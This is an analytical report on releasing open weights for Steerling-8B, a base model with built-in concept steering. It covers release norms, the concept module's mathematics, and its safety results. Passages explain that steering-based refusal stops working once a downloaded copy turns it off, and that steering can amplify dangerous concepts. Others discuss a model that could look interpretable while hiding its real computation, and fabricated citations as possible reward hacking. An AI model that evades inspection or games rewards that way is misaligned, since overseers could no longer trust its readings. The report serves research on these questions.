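# Releasing the Weights of Base Models Built for Control and Transparency

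## Open weights, base models and models built to be inspected

A large language model is a neural network, made of simple processing units arranged in layers, that produces text by predicting missing or upcoming words. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. Training adjusts these numbers, and an 8-billion-parameter model has eight billion of them. Anyone with the file of trained weights and a suitable computer can run the model, study it and change it, so developers have to decide whether to release that file and in what form. The answer may differ for a small new class of models with built-in tools for seeing which concepts drive an output and for strengthening or weakening their influence.

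### Pretraining, post-training and the base model

Developers first pretrain a language model on billions or trillions of examples of text and other content, which produces a base model. For leading models, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review supported by more than 30 countries. Developers then refine the base model in post-training, using demonstrations of good answers, human ratings of competing answers, and rewards for solving checkable problems. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at any point in this process, and the base checkpoint is the copy saved before post-training begins.

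*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares a base model with a post-trained one by giving both the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base produced the name George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, John McCain's Senate seat, an executive order on faith-based organisations, a deadline in an internet gambling law and, finally, the place of 2009 in the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training that base model, replied in two sentences that Bush was president in 2006 and served from January 2001 to January 2009. Both models named the right president, but the base model continued the prompt as though it were the opening of a web page.

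How much ability post-training adds determines how much a developer gives away by releasing a base model. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes post-training as "unlocking" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Lambert compares the base model to the chassis of a racing car, which a team builds on and improves over a season, but thinks the comparison now fits only lighter post-training, because frontier developers spend far more compute on that stage than they used to. A base model therefore probably has much of the finished model's ability, though how much depends on how the model is post-trained. It has not been trained to answer questions or to refuse them. OpenAI noted that a model that follows instructions well may also be easier to misuse, unless it learns to refuse some of them.

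### From closed to fully open

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lays out six levels of access, using systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022, whereas people often divide models into just "open" and "closed".

| Level | What people outside the developer get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Successive versions over a period of months | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
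| Hosted | Use through the developer's own interface | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Access from their own software, sometimes including fine-tuning (further training on chosen data) | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

Staged release fits a little awkwardly in this list because it is a route from one level to another, and a developer can't stay there. Bengio and colleagues leave it out of their seven-level version. They also distinguish models by licence, which changes the level of some models. Solaiman classes BLOOM, a multilingual model from a research community of over a thousand people, as fully open, but it is one level lower in their 2026 list because its licence restricts how people may use it.

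People use "open source" even more loosely. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) reserves the term for models that anyone may freely use, study, modify and share. Journalists and developers routinely apply it to Meta's Llama models, which have restrictive licences and come without their training code, so "open-weight" is more accurate.

These levels don't measure how many people use a model. Solaiman (2025) points out in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* that an open-weight model is useless to someone without the hardware to run it or a workable interface, while a closed chatbot with a simple text box can reach almost anyone. A model with 8 billion parameters is about a fiftieth the size of Llama 3.1 405B, so the cost of hardware excludes fewer people.

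### What changes once the weights are public

The largest step on the gradient is from API access to download, because three things first become true at that point.

A developer can't recall a model after releasing its weights. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a file down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but this doesn't remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. The developer also can't fix a flaw for every user at once, as a company running a closed model can. It can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch.

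Releasing a model's weights also means that no one can monitor its use centrally. Requests to a hosted model pass through the company's servers, where staff can look for abuse and close accounts, but a downloaded model may run on a laptop that is offline. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests a partial remedy, in which the platforms that distribute or run models periodically publish counts of downloads, queries or users. These counts would give some idea of the scale of use, but not of what a particular person did with a private copy.

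Finally, anyone can modify the copy they hold. A small team can adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking without paying for pretraining, but people can also strip out safeguards. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) notes that closed models have a similar weakness when their developers let customers fine-tune them. However, a company offering fine-tuning can inspect the data a customer submits and withdraw the service.

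Releasing weights also has benefits. A hospital that runs a model locally can keep patient records on its own machines, and a researcher with a permanent copy can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same weights. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that for models too weak to be dangerous, these benefits may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers are willing to accept.

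### Inspecting a finished model, or building one for inspection

Open weights let outsiders look inside a model, but the weights are billions of unlabelled numbers. Interpretability researchers try to turn those numbers into something a person can understand, and most of this work starts after training has finished. They might train a probe, a small classifier that tests whether a property of the text, such as its topic, can be predicted from the model's internal state. Or they might train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

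Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call such tools useful but argue that nothing in the model's original training made any of the tools' explanations a reliable way to understand or control it. A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. A feature may help to reconstruct the internal state without affecting the output. Even the reasoning that a model writes before its answer can be plausible but have little to do with how the model reached that answer.

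Their alternative is to make the explanation a step in the computation. The idea has a precedent in the concept bottleneck, a design from 2020 in which a network first maps an input *x* to scores for a set of human-labelled concepts *c*, and then works out its output *y* from those scores alone:

*x* → *c* → *y*

Because the output is computed only from the concept scores, changing a score changes the output in a predictable way, at least when the second step is a simple weighted sum. No list of concepts covers everything in ordinary language, so later designs add a channel for whatever the labels miss. The more of a prediction that runs through that channel, the less the labelled concepts explain. Madsen and colleagues work for a company whose product is the alternative they recommend. Their criticisms of after-the-fact tools may still be right, but whether built-in tools do better needs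 separate evidence.

That company is Guide Labs, and its model Steerling-8B is the running example below. On 23 February 2026, Guide Labs published the weights of the base model, along with code for running it. The model has 8 billion parameters and processed 1.35 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) in training. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the design lets a user trace any stretch of output to the prompt, to human-understandable concepts and to sources in the training data, and suppress or amplify a concept while the model runs, without retraining. Steerling-8B is open-weight but not fully open. Guide Labs put the code under a permissive licence but provided the weights for research and evaluation while it reviewed what the licences on its training data implied for people who use the weights.

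Built-in transparency and control could make a model safer to publish, but publication also gives everyone the controls. A reviewer could check which concepts lie behind a worrying output, and a business using the model could turn an unwanted concept down. Guide Labs even presents this kind of steering as a replacement for thousands of safety training examples. But two days after the release, Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* demonstrated adding concepts to the base model's output as well as suppressing them, and Madsen and colleagues describe either one as "a simple edit". A company that runs the model on its own servers decides who may make that edit, but once the weights are public, anyone who downloads them can make it.

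The fair comparison is with an ordinary open-weight model of similar ability, which anyone can already fine-tune. Steering adds risk only if it makes harmful changes easier or more effective than they already are. For it to add safety, people must actually use it for protection, and that protection must keep working in copies that others control.

### Release norms since GPT-2

A release norm is a shared expectation about what developers publish, to whom, and after which checks. Some norms are also law, but many are not. A developer who publishes a model card, a short document describing a model's uses and limits, may be following custom rather than law. Agreement on norms for releasing weights has been slow. Solaiman found in 2023 that the field had no standards body for such norms, and that only about half of natural language processing researchers thought developers were ethically responsible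 for later misuse of a system they had made public.

The argument goes back to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in four sizes and published only the smallest, with 124 million parameters. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) explains that the company worried people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million one in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. GPT-2 was what we now call a base model. It had not been trained to refuse requests, so withholding the weights was the main safeguard available.

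OpenAI spent the nine months on research, partly in-house and partly with four universities and institutes that studied the model under legal agreements or through a secure interface. At Cornell, researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the next size and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the largest model. But a team at the Middlebury Institute showed that fine-tuning could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on by itself.

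Meanwhile, outsiders were catching up. A student in Munich replicated GPT-2 but decided against publishing it after talking to researchers. A group at Brown University built a similar model and published it, partly to show that it was feasible. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy would no longer stop a motivated person. By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is weak support for staged release, because the company was mostly watching public forums, where a government or a serious criminal group would be unlikely to show up. One would also expect little misuse if GPT-2 wasn't very useful to criminals.

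OpenAI predicted in August 2019 that staged release, combined with sharing models with selected partners, would become a foundation of responsible publication. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) went further and proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear losing theirs over unflattering results. Instead, large companies mostly stopped publishing the weights of their strongest models. In 2022, Stability AI tried to stage the release of its image generator Stable Diffusion by offering it as a hosted service first, but the weights leaked 12 days later. A forum post titled *Staged release* observes that the term once meant publishing the weights of increasingly large models and now often means opening an API to a few users before the rest.

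Open weights came back to the centre of the field in 2025. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks, and in August OpenAI published its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Guide Labs has followed a different order from the one OpenAI used in 2019. It first released the full-size base weights all at once, so anyone could copy a model with no training to refuse. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) then announced in June 2026 that the instruction-tuned version, which is easier to use, was available by invitation on the company's own platform.

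## Establishing what the built-in controls do

Most of Steerling-8B is a transformer, the standard design for language models. For each position in a text, it produces a long list of numbers called the hidden state. In an ordinary model, a final layer converts the hidden state directly into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher score makes a token more likely to appear. Guide Labs put a concept module between the hidden state and the final layer. The module holds only about 4% of the model's parameters, and whether it can protect a published model depends on what it does to the hidden state.

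### Labelling the training text

A model can only learn named concepts if someone marks them in its training data. Madsen and colleagues found no existing list of concepts that was both broad and readable enough, so they built a labelling system called Atlas. They sampled 6.6 million documents and split them into 44 million chunks, most of them a few sentences long, because a long document often covers several unrelated subjects. A Mistral language model wrote 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk, describing features such as topic, purpose and tone. This produced about 500 million tags, of which 14 million were distinct. The team grouped the tags by meaning, discarded incoherent groups, named the rest and merged near-duplicates, which left just over 33,000 concepts. They then trained a smaller model to recognise these concepts and ran it over the whole training corpus, about 11 billion chunks.

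Language models therefore did nearly all the labelling, and the team had people check a sample. Nine annotators looked at lists of words that are unusually common in chunks with a particular label, without seeing the label itself. Across 100 concepts, they recognised an idea in the words in 55% of responses and called the words incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a second round covering 34 concepts, annotators rated how well different names fitted the words. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, against 3.50 for names that people had written. So the labels mostly describe the training text sensibly, though a fair number are vague. The study didn't test how the finished model uses them.

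### Splitting the hidden state

According to Guide Labs' *Steerling*, the page for the released software package, the module has 33,732 known concepts, which come from Atlas, and 101,196 discovered concepts, which it learned during training without preset definitions. Each concept's embedding, a list of numbers as long as the hidden state, acts as its direction.

At each position, the module reads the hidden state *h* and gives every concept an activation between 0 and 1. It multiplies each embedding by its activation and adds up the results. The total for the known concepts is *k̂*, and the total for the discovered ones is *û*. Whatever remains is the residual, *ε*:

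*ε* = *h* − *k̂* − *û*

The module then passes on the sum of all three parts, which is equation 5 in the paper:

*h̄* = *k̂* + *û* + *ε*

The final version uses only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest discovered ones at each position, so someone checking a token has at most 160 concepts to look at, plus the residual.

Discovered concepts come without names, so Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* interprets each one by looking at which vocabulary tokens its embedding favours. The company criticises this kind of after-the-fact interpretation in ordinary models, although here the direction being interpreted is part of the model. To save memory, Guide Labs also built all 101,196 discovered embeddings from 256 shared directions. The discovered part of the hidden state is therefore confined to a 256-dimensional subspace, and anything outside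 it that the known concepts also miss has to go into the residual.

### Four training losses

Nothing in this design forces the split to be meaningful. The module could leave everything in the residual, or use the "cooking" direction for something unrelated to food. Madsen and colleagues discourage this with four losses, which are penalties that training tries to reduce:

*L* = *L*<sub>LM</sub> + *λ*<sub>concept</sub>*L*<sub>concept</sub> + *λ*<sub>rec</sub>*L*<sub>rec</sub> + *λ*<sub>indep</sub>*L*<sub>indep</sub>

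Each *λ* sets how much weight a penalty gets.

The language modelling loss, *L*<sub>LM</sub>, trains Steerling-8B to predict text from *h̄*, the module's output. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, so it is trained to fill in tokens hidden at random in a passage. To generate text, it starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills in its most confident predictions first.

The concept loss compares the activations with Atlas's labels. A label says that a concept appears somewhere in a chunk, without saying where, so the loss uses the probability that the concept appears at least once:

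1 − ∏<sub>*t*</sub>(1 − *k*<sub>*c,t*</sub>)

Here *k*<sub>*c,t*</sub> is the activation of concept *c* at token *t*. Invented activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 in a three-token chunk give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. If the concept is labelled as present, training pushes that number towards 1.

The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to match what remains of the hidden state after subtracting the correctly labelled known concepts, which shrinks the residual. The independence loss penalises the discovered part for varying with the known part, so that the two don't contain the same information.

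During training, Guide Labs also randomly drops some of the residual, at a rate of 10% in pretraining and 30% in a shorter final phase, to keep the model from relying on it too heavily. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier design with no residual, in which every prediction had to pass through concepts. Madsen and colleagues compared the two designs at 1 billion parameters and kept the residual because the model without it was weaker.

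### How a token gets its score

The final layer holds a list of weights *W*<sub>*y*</sub> for each token *y*. It multiplies each entry of *h̄* by the matching weight and adds up the products, an operation written with a dot. Because this step is linear, the token's score *ℓ*<sub>*y*</sub> splits exactly into three parts:

*ℓ*<sub>*y*</sub> = *k̂*·*W*<sub>*y*</sub> + *û*·*W*<sub>*y*</sub> + *ε*·*W*<sub>*y*</sub>

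The first two parts split further into one term for each concept.

Here is an example with invented numbers and a hidden state of two entries, *h* = (3, 2). The model is choosing between "oven", with weights (2, 0.5), and "court", with weights (0.5, 2). The known concept "cooking" has the embedding (2, 0) and an activation of 0.9, so it contributes (1.8, 0). "Law" contributes (0, 0.2), and a discovered concept contributes (0.8, 0.8). Subtracting all of these from *h* leaves a residual of (0.4, 1.0).

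| Source of the score (invented numbers) | "oven" | "court" |
|---|---|---|
| Known concept: cooking | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Known concept: law | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Discovered concept | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Residual | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| **Total** | **7.0** | **5.5** |
| Total with cooking set to 0 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Total with cooking set to 0 and no residual | 2.1 | 2.4 |

"Oven" initially scores 7.0 and "court" scores 5.5. Setting the activation of cooking to 0, without retraining the model or changing the prompt or anything else, lowers the score of "oven" by 3.6, to 3.4, and that of "court" by only 0.9, to 4.6, so "court" now scores higher.

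### Steering towards a concept or away from it

Madsen and colleagues don't amplify a concept by changing its activation in the module. They go further back, into the transformer. They scale the concept's embedding *K*<sub>*c*</sub> to a length of 1, giving a direction *e*<sub>*c*</sub>, and add it to the hidden state at every blank position *t*, in every layer *l* from a chosen layer onwards:

*h*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>(*l*)</sup> ← *h*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>(*l*)</sup> + *γe*<sub>*c*</sub>,  for *l* ≥ *L*<sub>inj</sub>

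The strength *γ* needs calibrating, because the same strength moves token scores much more for some concepts than for others. They divide a fixed target *τ* by the largest effect the direction can have on any token:

*γ* = *τ* / max<sub>*y*</sub>(*e*<sub>*c*</sub>·*W*<sub>*y*</sub>)

In the invented example, the cooking direction is (1, 0) and its largest effect is 2, on "oven". A target of 4 therefore gives a strength of 4 / 2 = 2. A concept with a largest effect of 0.5 would need a strength of 4 / 0.5 = 8. This calibration is approximate because it assumes that the direction reaches the final layer unchanged. In practice, the model adds the direction at many layers, and later layers transform what earlier layers added.

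To suppress a concept, they use a negative *γ* and also lower the scores of the tokens *v* that the concept favours, with a suppression strength *s*:

*ℓ*<sub>*v*</sub> → *ℓ*<sub>*v*</sub> − *s* · max(0, *e*<sub>*c*</sub>·*W*<sub>*v*</sub>)

Without the maximum, subtraction would raise the score of any token that points away from the concept. When Guide Labs suppressed a publishing concept without it, the scores of unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" rose. A simpler method, which Guide Labs calls bottleneck intervention, edits the concept's activation inside the module, as in the cooking example.

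Researchers were already steering ordinary models by adding directions to their hidden states, but they have to estimate each direction from a finished model, whereas Steerling-8B's directions are among its own parameters. Early results were mixed, although built-in directions might be expected to make steering work better. Madsen and colleagues compared steering with putting the concept's name and description in the prompt, using a checkpoint from late in pretraining and 72 random concepts. A language model scored each output from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and from 0 to 2 for the quality of the text.

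| Checkpoint and method | Concept score | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 |
| Late pretraining, prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 |
| Late pretraining, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 |
| After the final training phase, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did but damaged the text, so prompting had the higher combined score, 1.156 to 1.020. About a third of concepts did not activate at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues attributed this to the absence of steering during training, and added four short phases of training with steering to the final 150 billion tokens. Steering's combined score rose to 1.148, slightly below prompting's score on the earlier checkpoint.

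In a similar test of 100 concepts with 20 prompts each, Guide Labs raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and kept 84% of the original text quality. This is decent evidence that steering works on average. But steering isn't clearly better at adding a topic to the output than typing the topic into the prompt, which anyone can do with any base model.

### What the module does when nobody is steering

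Substituting the definition of the residual into equation 5 gives:

*h̄* = *k̂* + *û* + (*h* − *k̂* − *û*) = *h*

With the residual kept and no steering, the known and discovered parts cancel, so the final layer receives exactly the hidden state it would have received without the concept module. In the invented example, multiplying *h* by the weights for "oven" gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 0.5 = 7.0, the same total as in the table, without using any concepts. If the module had given cooking an activation of 0.1 instead of 0.9, the residual would have made up the difference and the total would still be 7.0.

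The model code that Guide Labs published with the weights does the same thing. When the residual setting is on, the code computes the two concept totals, subtracts them from the hidden state to get the residual, adds all three back together and passes the sum to the final layer. That sum equals the original hidden state, apart from tiny rounding errors.

The code also has to stop the residual from undoing a user's edits, so it leaves the residual out when someone sets the activation of a known concept. The edited run then has both a changed concept and no residual, as the last row of the table shows for the invented example. Some of the change in the output may therefore come from losing the residual. To separate the two effects, an experiment would need a run with the residual removed and no concept edited. If someone edits only a discovered concept, the code keeps the residual and computes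 it after the edit, so the residual cancels the edit and the output stays the same.

Amplification gets around this by changing *h* itself before it reaches the module, which then passes the changed hidden state on. Amplification would therefore work just as well with the module deleted, provided someone kept a copy of the concept's embedding.

The controls don't restrict what users can do with the model. Someone who downloads Steerling-8B and leaves the steering settings alone has an ordinary base model, and could delete the module without affecting its output. Suppressing a concept doesn't change the weights, so whoever runs the model has to suppress it again each time. Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* reports running the model in 16.3 GB of graphics memory, which some high-end gaming cards have. The earlier design without a residual would have made concepts harder to bypass,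 but users could still have set the activations however they liked.

### How much of the prediction runs through concepts

Guide Labs' main evidence that the concepts do real work is that over 84% of the token-level contribution comes from the concept module. For each predicted token, Madsen and colleagues take the absolute sizes of the three parts of its score and calculate:

(|*k̂*·*W*<sub>*y*</sub>| + |*û*·*W*<sub>*y*</sub>|) / (|*k̂*·*W*<sub>*y*</sub>| + |*û*·*W*<sub>*y*</sub>| + |*ε*·*W*<sub>*y*</sub>|)

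The paper reports that, on text the model didn't see in training, this measure averages 85.1% at the end of pretraining and 87.6% after the final phase.

This figure counts discovered concepts as well as labelled ones. In the invented example, "oven" gets 5.7 of its 7.0 points (81%) from the module, but only 3.7 (53%) from labelled concepts. A reviewer would want to know the real split, which could be better or worse, because discovered concepts don't come with explanations. Using absolute sizes can also overstate the module's share when its parts have opposite signs. If the known part contributed +10, the discovered part −9 and the residual +1, the formula would give 95%, even though the residual supplied half of the final score of 2.

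Guide Labs also removed the residual from the trained model and found only a small effect on several standard benchmarks. This is better evidence than the 84%, since it measures what the model can do without the residual. It seems to conflict with the reason for keeping the residual, which was that models trained without it were weaker. But the two results can both be right, because one came from removing the residual after training and the other from training without it, and the models were different sizes. The loss could also be larger on other benchmarks.

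The company also reports that the model detects known concepts with 96.2% AUC. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen text containing a concept gets a higher score for it than a randomly chosen text without it, so guessing would give 50%. The result is strong, but the labels almost certainly came from Atlas, the system used to train the model. It therefore mostly shows that Steerling-8B has learned to reproduce Atlas's labels, and reproducing a wrong label would count as a success.

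The scaling runs test whether the module makes models weaker. Ismail and colleagues trained next-token models and diffusion models at three sizes, with and without the module, and found nearly the same average accuracy on five benchmarks. Madsen and colleagues ran a more thorough test, training four to six model sizes at each of four compute budgets. They found a small drop in performance that didn't grow as compute increased, while the measures of interpretability improved. From the small models, they predicted that Steerling-8B would have a validation loss of 2.61, where lower is better, but the actual loss was 2.72. They also predicted that the concept module would account for 91.9% of the score, which was a little optimistic too.

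However, the small models with the module covered only a 30-fold range of training compute. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much as the largest of them, and the paper compares it only with other developers' models. It averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, ahead of Llama 2 7B at 48.2% but behind Llama 3 8B at 60.0% and OLMo 2 7B at 67.3%. Those developers used between 2 and 16 times as much compute, so the comparison can't separate any performance loss caused by the module from the effect of less training. The module probably reduces performance only slightly at 8 billion parameters, but the direct evidence for this comes from much smaller models.

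### From 80% to 29% harmful answers

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports the result most relevant to safety. The company sampled prompts from WildGuard, a safety-testing dataset, in categories including weapons, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation. The base model gave harmful answers to 80% of them. Concept control reduced this to 29%, which Guide Labs says is a bigger effect than fine-tuning on 10,000 corrective examples had.

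Concept control here includes two techniques. One suppresses concepts that are active when the model writes something harmful. The other records the pattern of concept activations behind a refusal and imposes that pattern while the model answers a harmful prompt. The post says the 29% figure comes from combining the two, but its chart caption attributes the figure to both approaches, which could mean each one separately.

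Guide Labs compared concept control on Steerling-8B with fine-tuning on a Llama 8B base model. These models have different training data and abilities, and may have started with different rates of harmful answers. To find out which method works better, the company would need to fine-tune Steerling-8B on the same 10,000 examples and test both versions on the same prompts.

A bigger gap is that the post has no results for harmless prompts. Imposing a refusal pattern on every prompt would bring harmful answers close to zero but also make the model useless, so it matters how the system selects prompts for refusal. If a person or a separate classifier picks out the harmful prompts first, much of the protection comes from that step. A useful test would include questions that sound dangerous but aren't, such as how to store household chemicals safely, and count how often the model wrongly refuses.

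In the post, Guide Labs also doesn't say how many prompts it used or who judged the answers, so it is hard to know how precise the figures are. It doesn't describe any attempt to get around the controls by rewording a request. The company calls this an initial evaluation and acknowledges that it has only begun to test the method's reliability. The remaining 29% is also high for a product that strangers can use.

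I think the result shows that concept control can change how a base model responds to harmful requests, which is notable for a model with no refusal training.

The effect lasts only while the controls are on. In a downloaded copy with steering off, the rate returns to 80%. The test also doesn't measure how much harm a person could do by amplifying a dangerous concept instead.

### How far the explanations reach

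The exact sum covers only the last step of the computation. It can show that cooking added 3.6 points to "oven", but not why the transformer produced a hidden state in which cooking was so active. To trace an activation back to the prompt, Ismail and colleagues use integrated gradients, which estimates each word's influence by gradually replacing a blank with the real word and tracking the change. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit and promise answers to particular questions about an output, without claiming that people can understand the whole model.

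The sum would be exact even if every label were wrong, because the residual is whatever the concepts leave over. Madsen and colleagues discuss one way labels can mislead, called concept leakage, in which a direction labelled "sports" also carries information about gender. A reviewer who trusted that label could miss the gender information, and a user who suppressed "sports" would change more than they intended. When a language model rated how well the tokens favoured by a sample of known concepts matched the concepts' names, the average was 3.77 out of 5, so the names are a decent guide but not a reliable list of everything a direction carries.

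Tracing outputs to training data is weaker still. The system averages the hidden states across a chunk of output, converts the result into the format of a separate embedding model, and searches 11 billion stored chunks for the most similar ones. According to the paper, this method finds similar text and doesn't estimate influence, although Guide Labs describes it as tracing an output to the documents that shaped it. A document could closely resemble an output without having affected it, for instance if the model learned the same thing from thousands of other documents. Showing influence would require estimating what the model would have written without that document. Similarity search can still help an auditor find suspicious material in the corpus.

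A more basic objection, raised in a LessWrong post about the Guide Labs release, is that rewarding a model for matching concept labels could make it look interpretable without those concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The same concern applies whenever a model is trained on the output of the tool people use to inspect it, since the model may learn to produce the right readings while other computations determine its decisions.

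Guide Labs replies that the concepts feed directly into the final layer, so the company can calculate the effect of any concept on any token's score. It also argues that learning the concepts during pretraining avoids a problem with sparse autoencoders, which can find different features each time someone trains them on the same model.

The reply is right about edits. If someone removes the cooking concept and stops the residual from compensating, the scores change by the predicted amount. But in an ordinary run the residual does compensate, and changing the activations while holding the hidden state fixed doesn't affect the output. In that case the activations describe the hidden state, and the critics are partly right. The best argument for Guide Labs' position is that training repeatedly dropped parts of the residual, which favored storing useful information in the concepts. The benchmark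 test without the residual suggests that this worked. Neither side has shown whether a concept's label matches the concept's role in the model's earlier layers, where most of the computation happens.

### Other models built for inspection

OpenAI has tried to make those earlier layers easier to follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues trained small models in which most weights are zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. They then removed everything a model didn't need for a simple task, such as closing a Python string with the right quotation mark, and could follow the remaining connections step by step. This explains much more of the computation than Steerling-8B's final sum does, but only for narrow tasks, and they had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. OpenAI published code and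 the weights of a small model for research.

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun and colleagues, 2025) is closer to Steerling-8B. It adds a layer of named concepts to an existing language model to classify or generate text, and people can steer the output by changing the concepts' activations. The concept lists are specific to a task. For sorting news articles, Madsen and colleagues mention categories such as world, sport, business and technology. Sun and colleagues published their code. Steerling-8B has far more named concepts and learned them during pretraining, but its residual lets the final layer use information that bypasses them.

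## Deciding which parts to publish, and what researchers gain from each

Outsiders could settle several of the open questions about Steerling-8B, but the files they need depend on the question. Anyone with the weights can measure how much worse the model does without its residual. To find out whether the concept module weakens an 8-billion-parameter model, researchers would have to train a second one without the module, which takes the training data, the training code and a great deal of money.

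Two standards set out what an open release should contain. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. It requires the weights, the code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data (but not the data itself) for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The Model Openness Framework, a 2024 scheme backed by the Linux Foundation, sorts releases into three classes. The lowest covers the final weights and documentation, the middle one adds code for training, testing and running the model, and the highest adds the training data and checkpoints from during training. Steerling-8B doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, because Guide Labs has kept the training code private and offers the weights only for research and evaluation.

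The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 in November 2025, in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters. It is an ordinary transformer with no concept module, and its transparency comes from the training data, code and checkpoints the institute published with it.

| Part | Steerling-8B | Olmo 3 | What outsiders can study with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Public for the base model | Public | What happens inside the model, and what changes when they edit it |
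| Intermediate checkpoints | None announced | Public | When in training a behaviour appears |
| Concept labels | Public for a different corpus | No equivalent | Whether a label fits the text it marks |
| Training data or an index | Main sources named, index private | Public | Whether the model saw a particular text |
| Training code | Private | Public | Whether a design choice caused a result |
| Inspection tools | Public for concepts, by invitation for training data | Search for word-for-word matches in the training data | Which concepts or documents relate to an output |

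### Final weights and inspection tools

An API returns text and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens. A researcher with the weights can also read the hidden states, edit them and run the model again. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, used this access to test whether a simple probe could detect from a model's hidden states that the model was making up a reference. Naboulsi decided in advance that if the probe did no better than chance, this would show that the probe hadn't carried over to this task, not that the model had no internal sign of fabrication.

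For Steerling-8B, Guide Labs provides three notebooks and a script for running six standard benchmarks. One notebook generates text, another splits each token's score into its known, discovered and residual parts, and the third lists the concepts behind a chunk of output. A researcher could use these tools to do a control run missing from Guide Labs' steering evidence, with the residual turned off and every concept unchanged.

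To test a named concept, researchers also need a list matching the model's concept numbers to names. In version 0.1.0, the first release of its software package, Guide Labs pointed users to a file of concept descriptions that came with the weights. In version 0.1.2, it replaced that passage with a promise of a full walkthrough "over the coming weeks", and it was still promising one on the project's GitHub page in June 2026. Researchers could work out rough names from the weights by looking at which tokens each concept makes more likely, but they would be testing their own guesses as well as the model. A table of names is tiny next to 8 billion weights, so documenting it clearly is probably the easiest improvement Guide Labs could make.

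### Base and intermediate checkpoints

Answering Naboulsi's main question required more than one set of weights per model. Language models often invent citations, and one explanation is that post-training rewards answers that look well sourced. Researchers can't test this by comparing finished models from different companies, because those also differ in size, pretraining data and much else. A base model and its post-trained versions share their pretraining, so any difference between them must come from post-training.

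Naboulsi used twelve open-weight checkpoints from three model lines. They covered up to four stages: the base model, fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning. Naboulsi asked each checkpoint 900 questions about US case law, scientific research and medicine. A third of the questions had well-known sources, a third had real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct source. Naboulsi fixed the questions and registered the hypotheses before running any model.

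The base models fabricated citations at a rate of 4.8%, and the post-trained ones at 56.7%. When Naboulsi changed only the prompt, to ask for citations, fabrication rose sharply in the post-trained checkpoints and fell in the three base models. The two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. The difference was 41.5 points after Naboulsi added three more checkpoints, although one of the new base models fabricated more when asked for citations. Asking only for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length doesn't explain the result.

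This is good evidence that post-training changes how models cite, but much weaker evidence about why. Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most on the questions where it was most tempting, and it didn't. Instruction-following alone could produce the same pattern, since a model trained to follow instructions will supply citations when asked. A base model that treats a question as the opening of a web page may not supply any. To show that the reward itself causes fabrication, researchers would have to change the reward and retrain the model.

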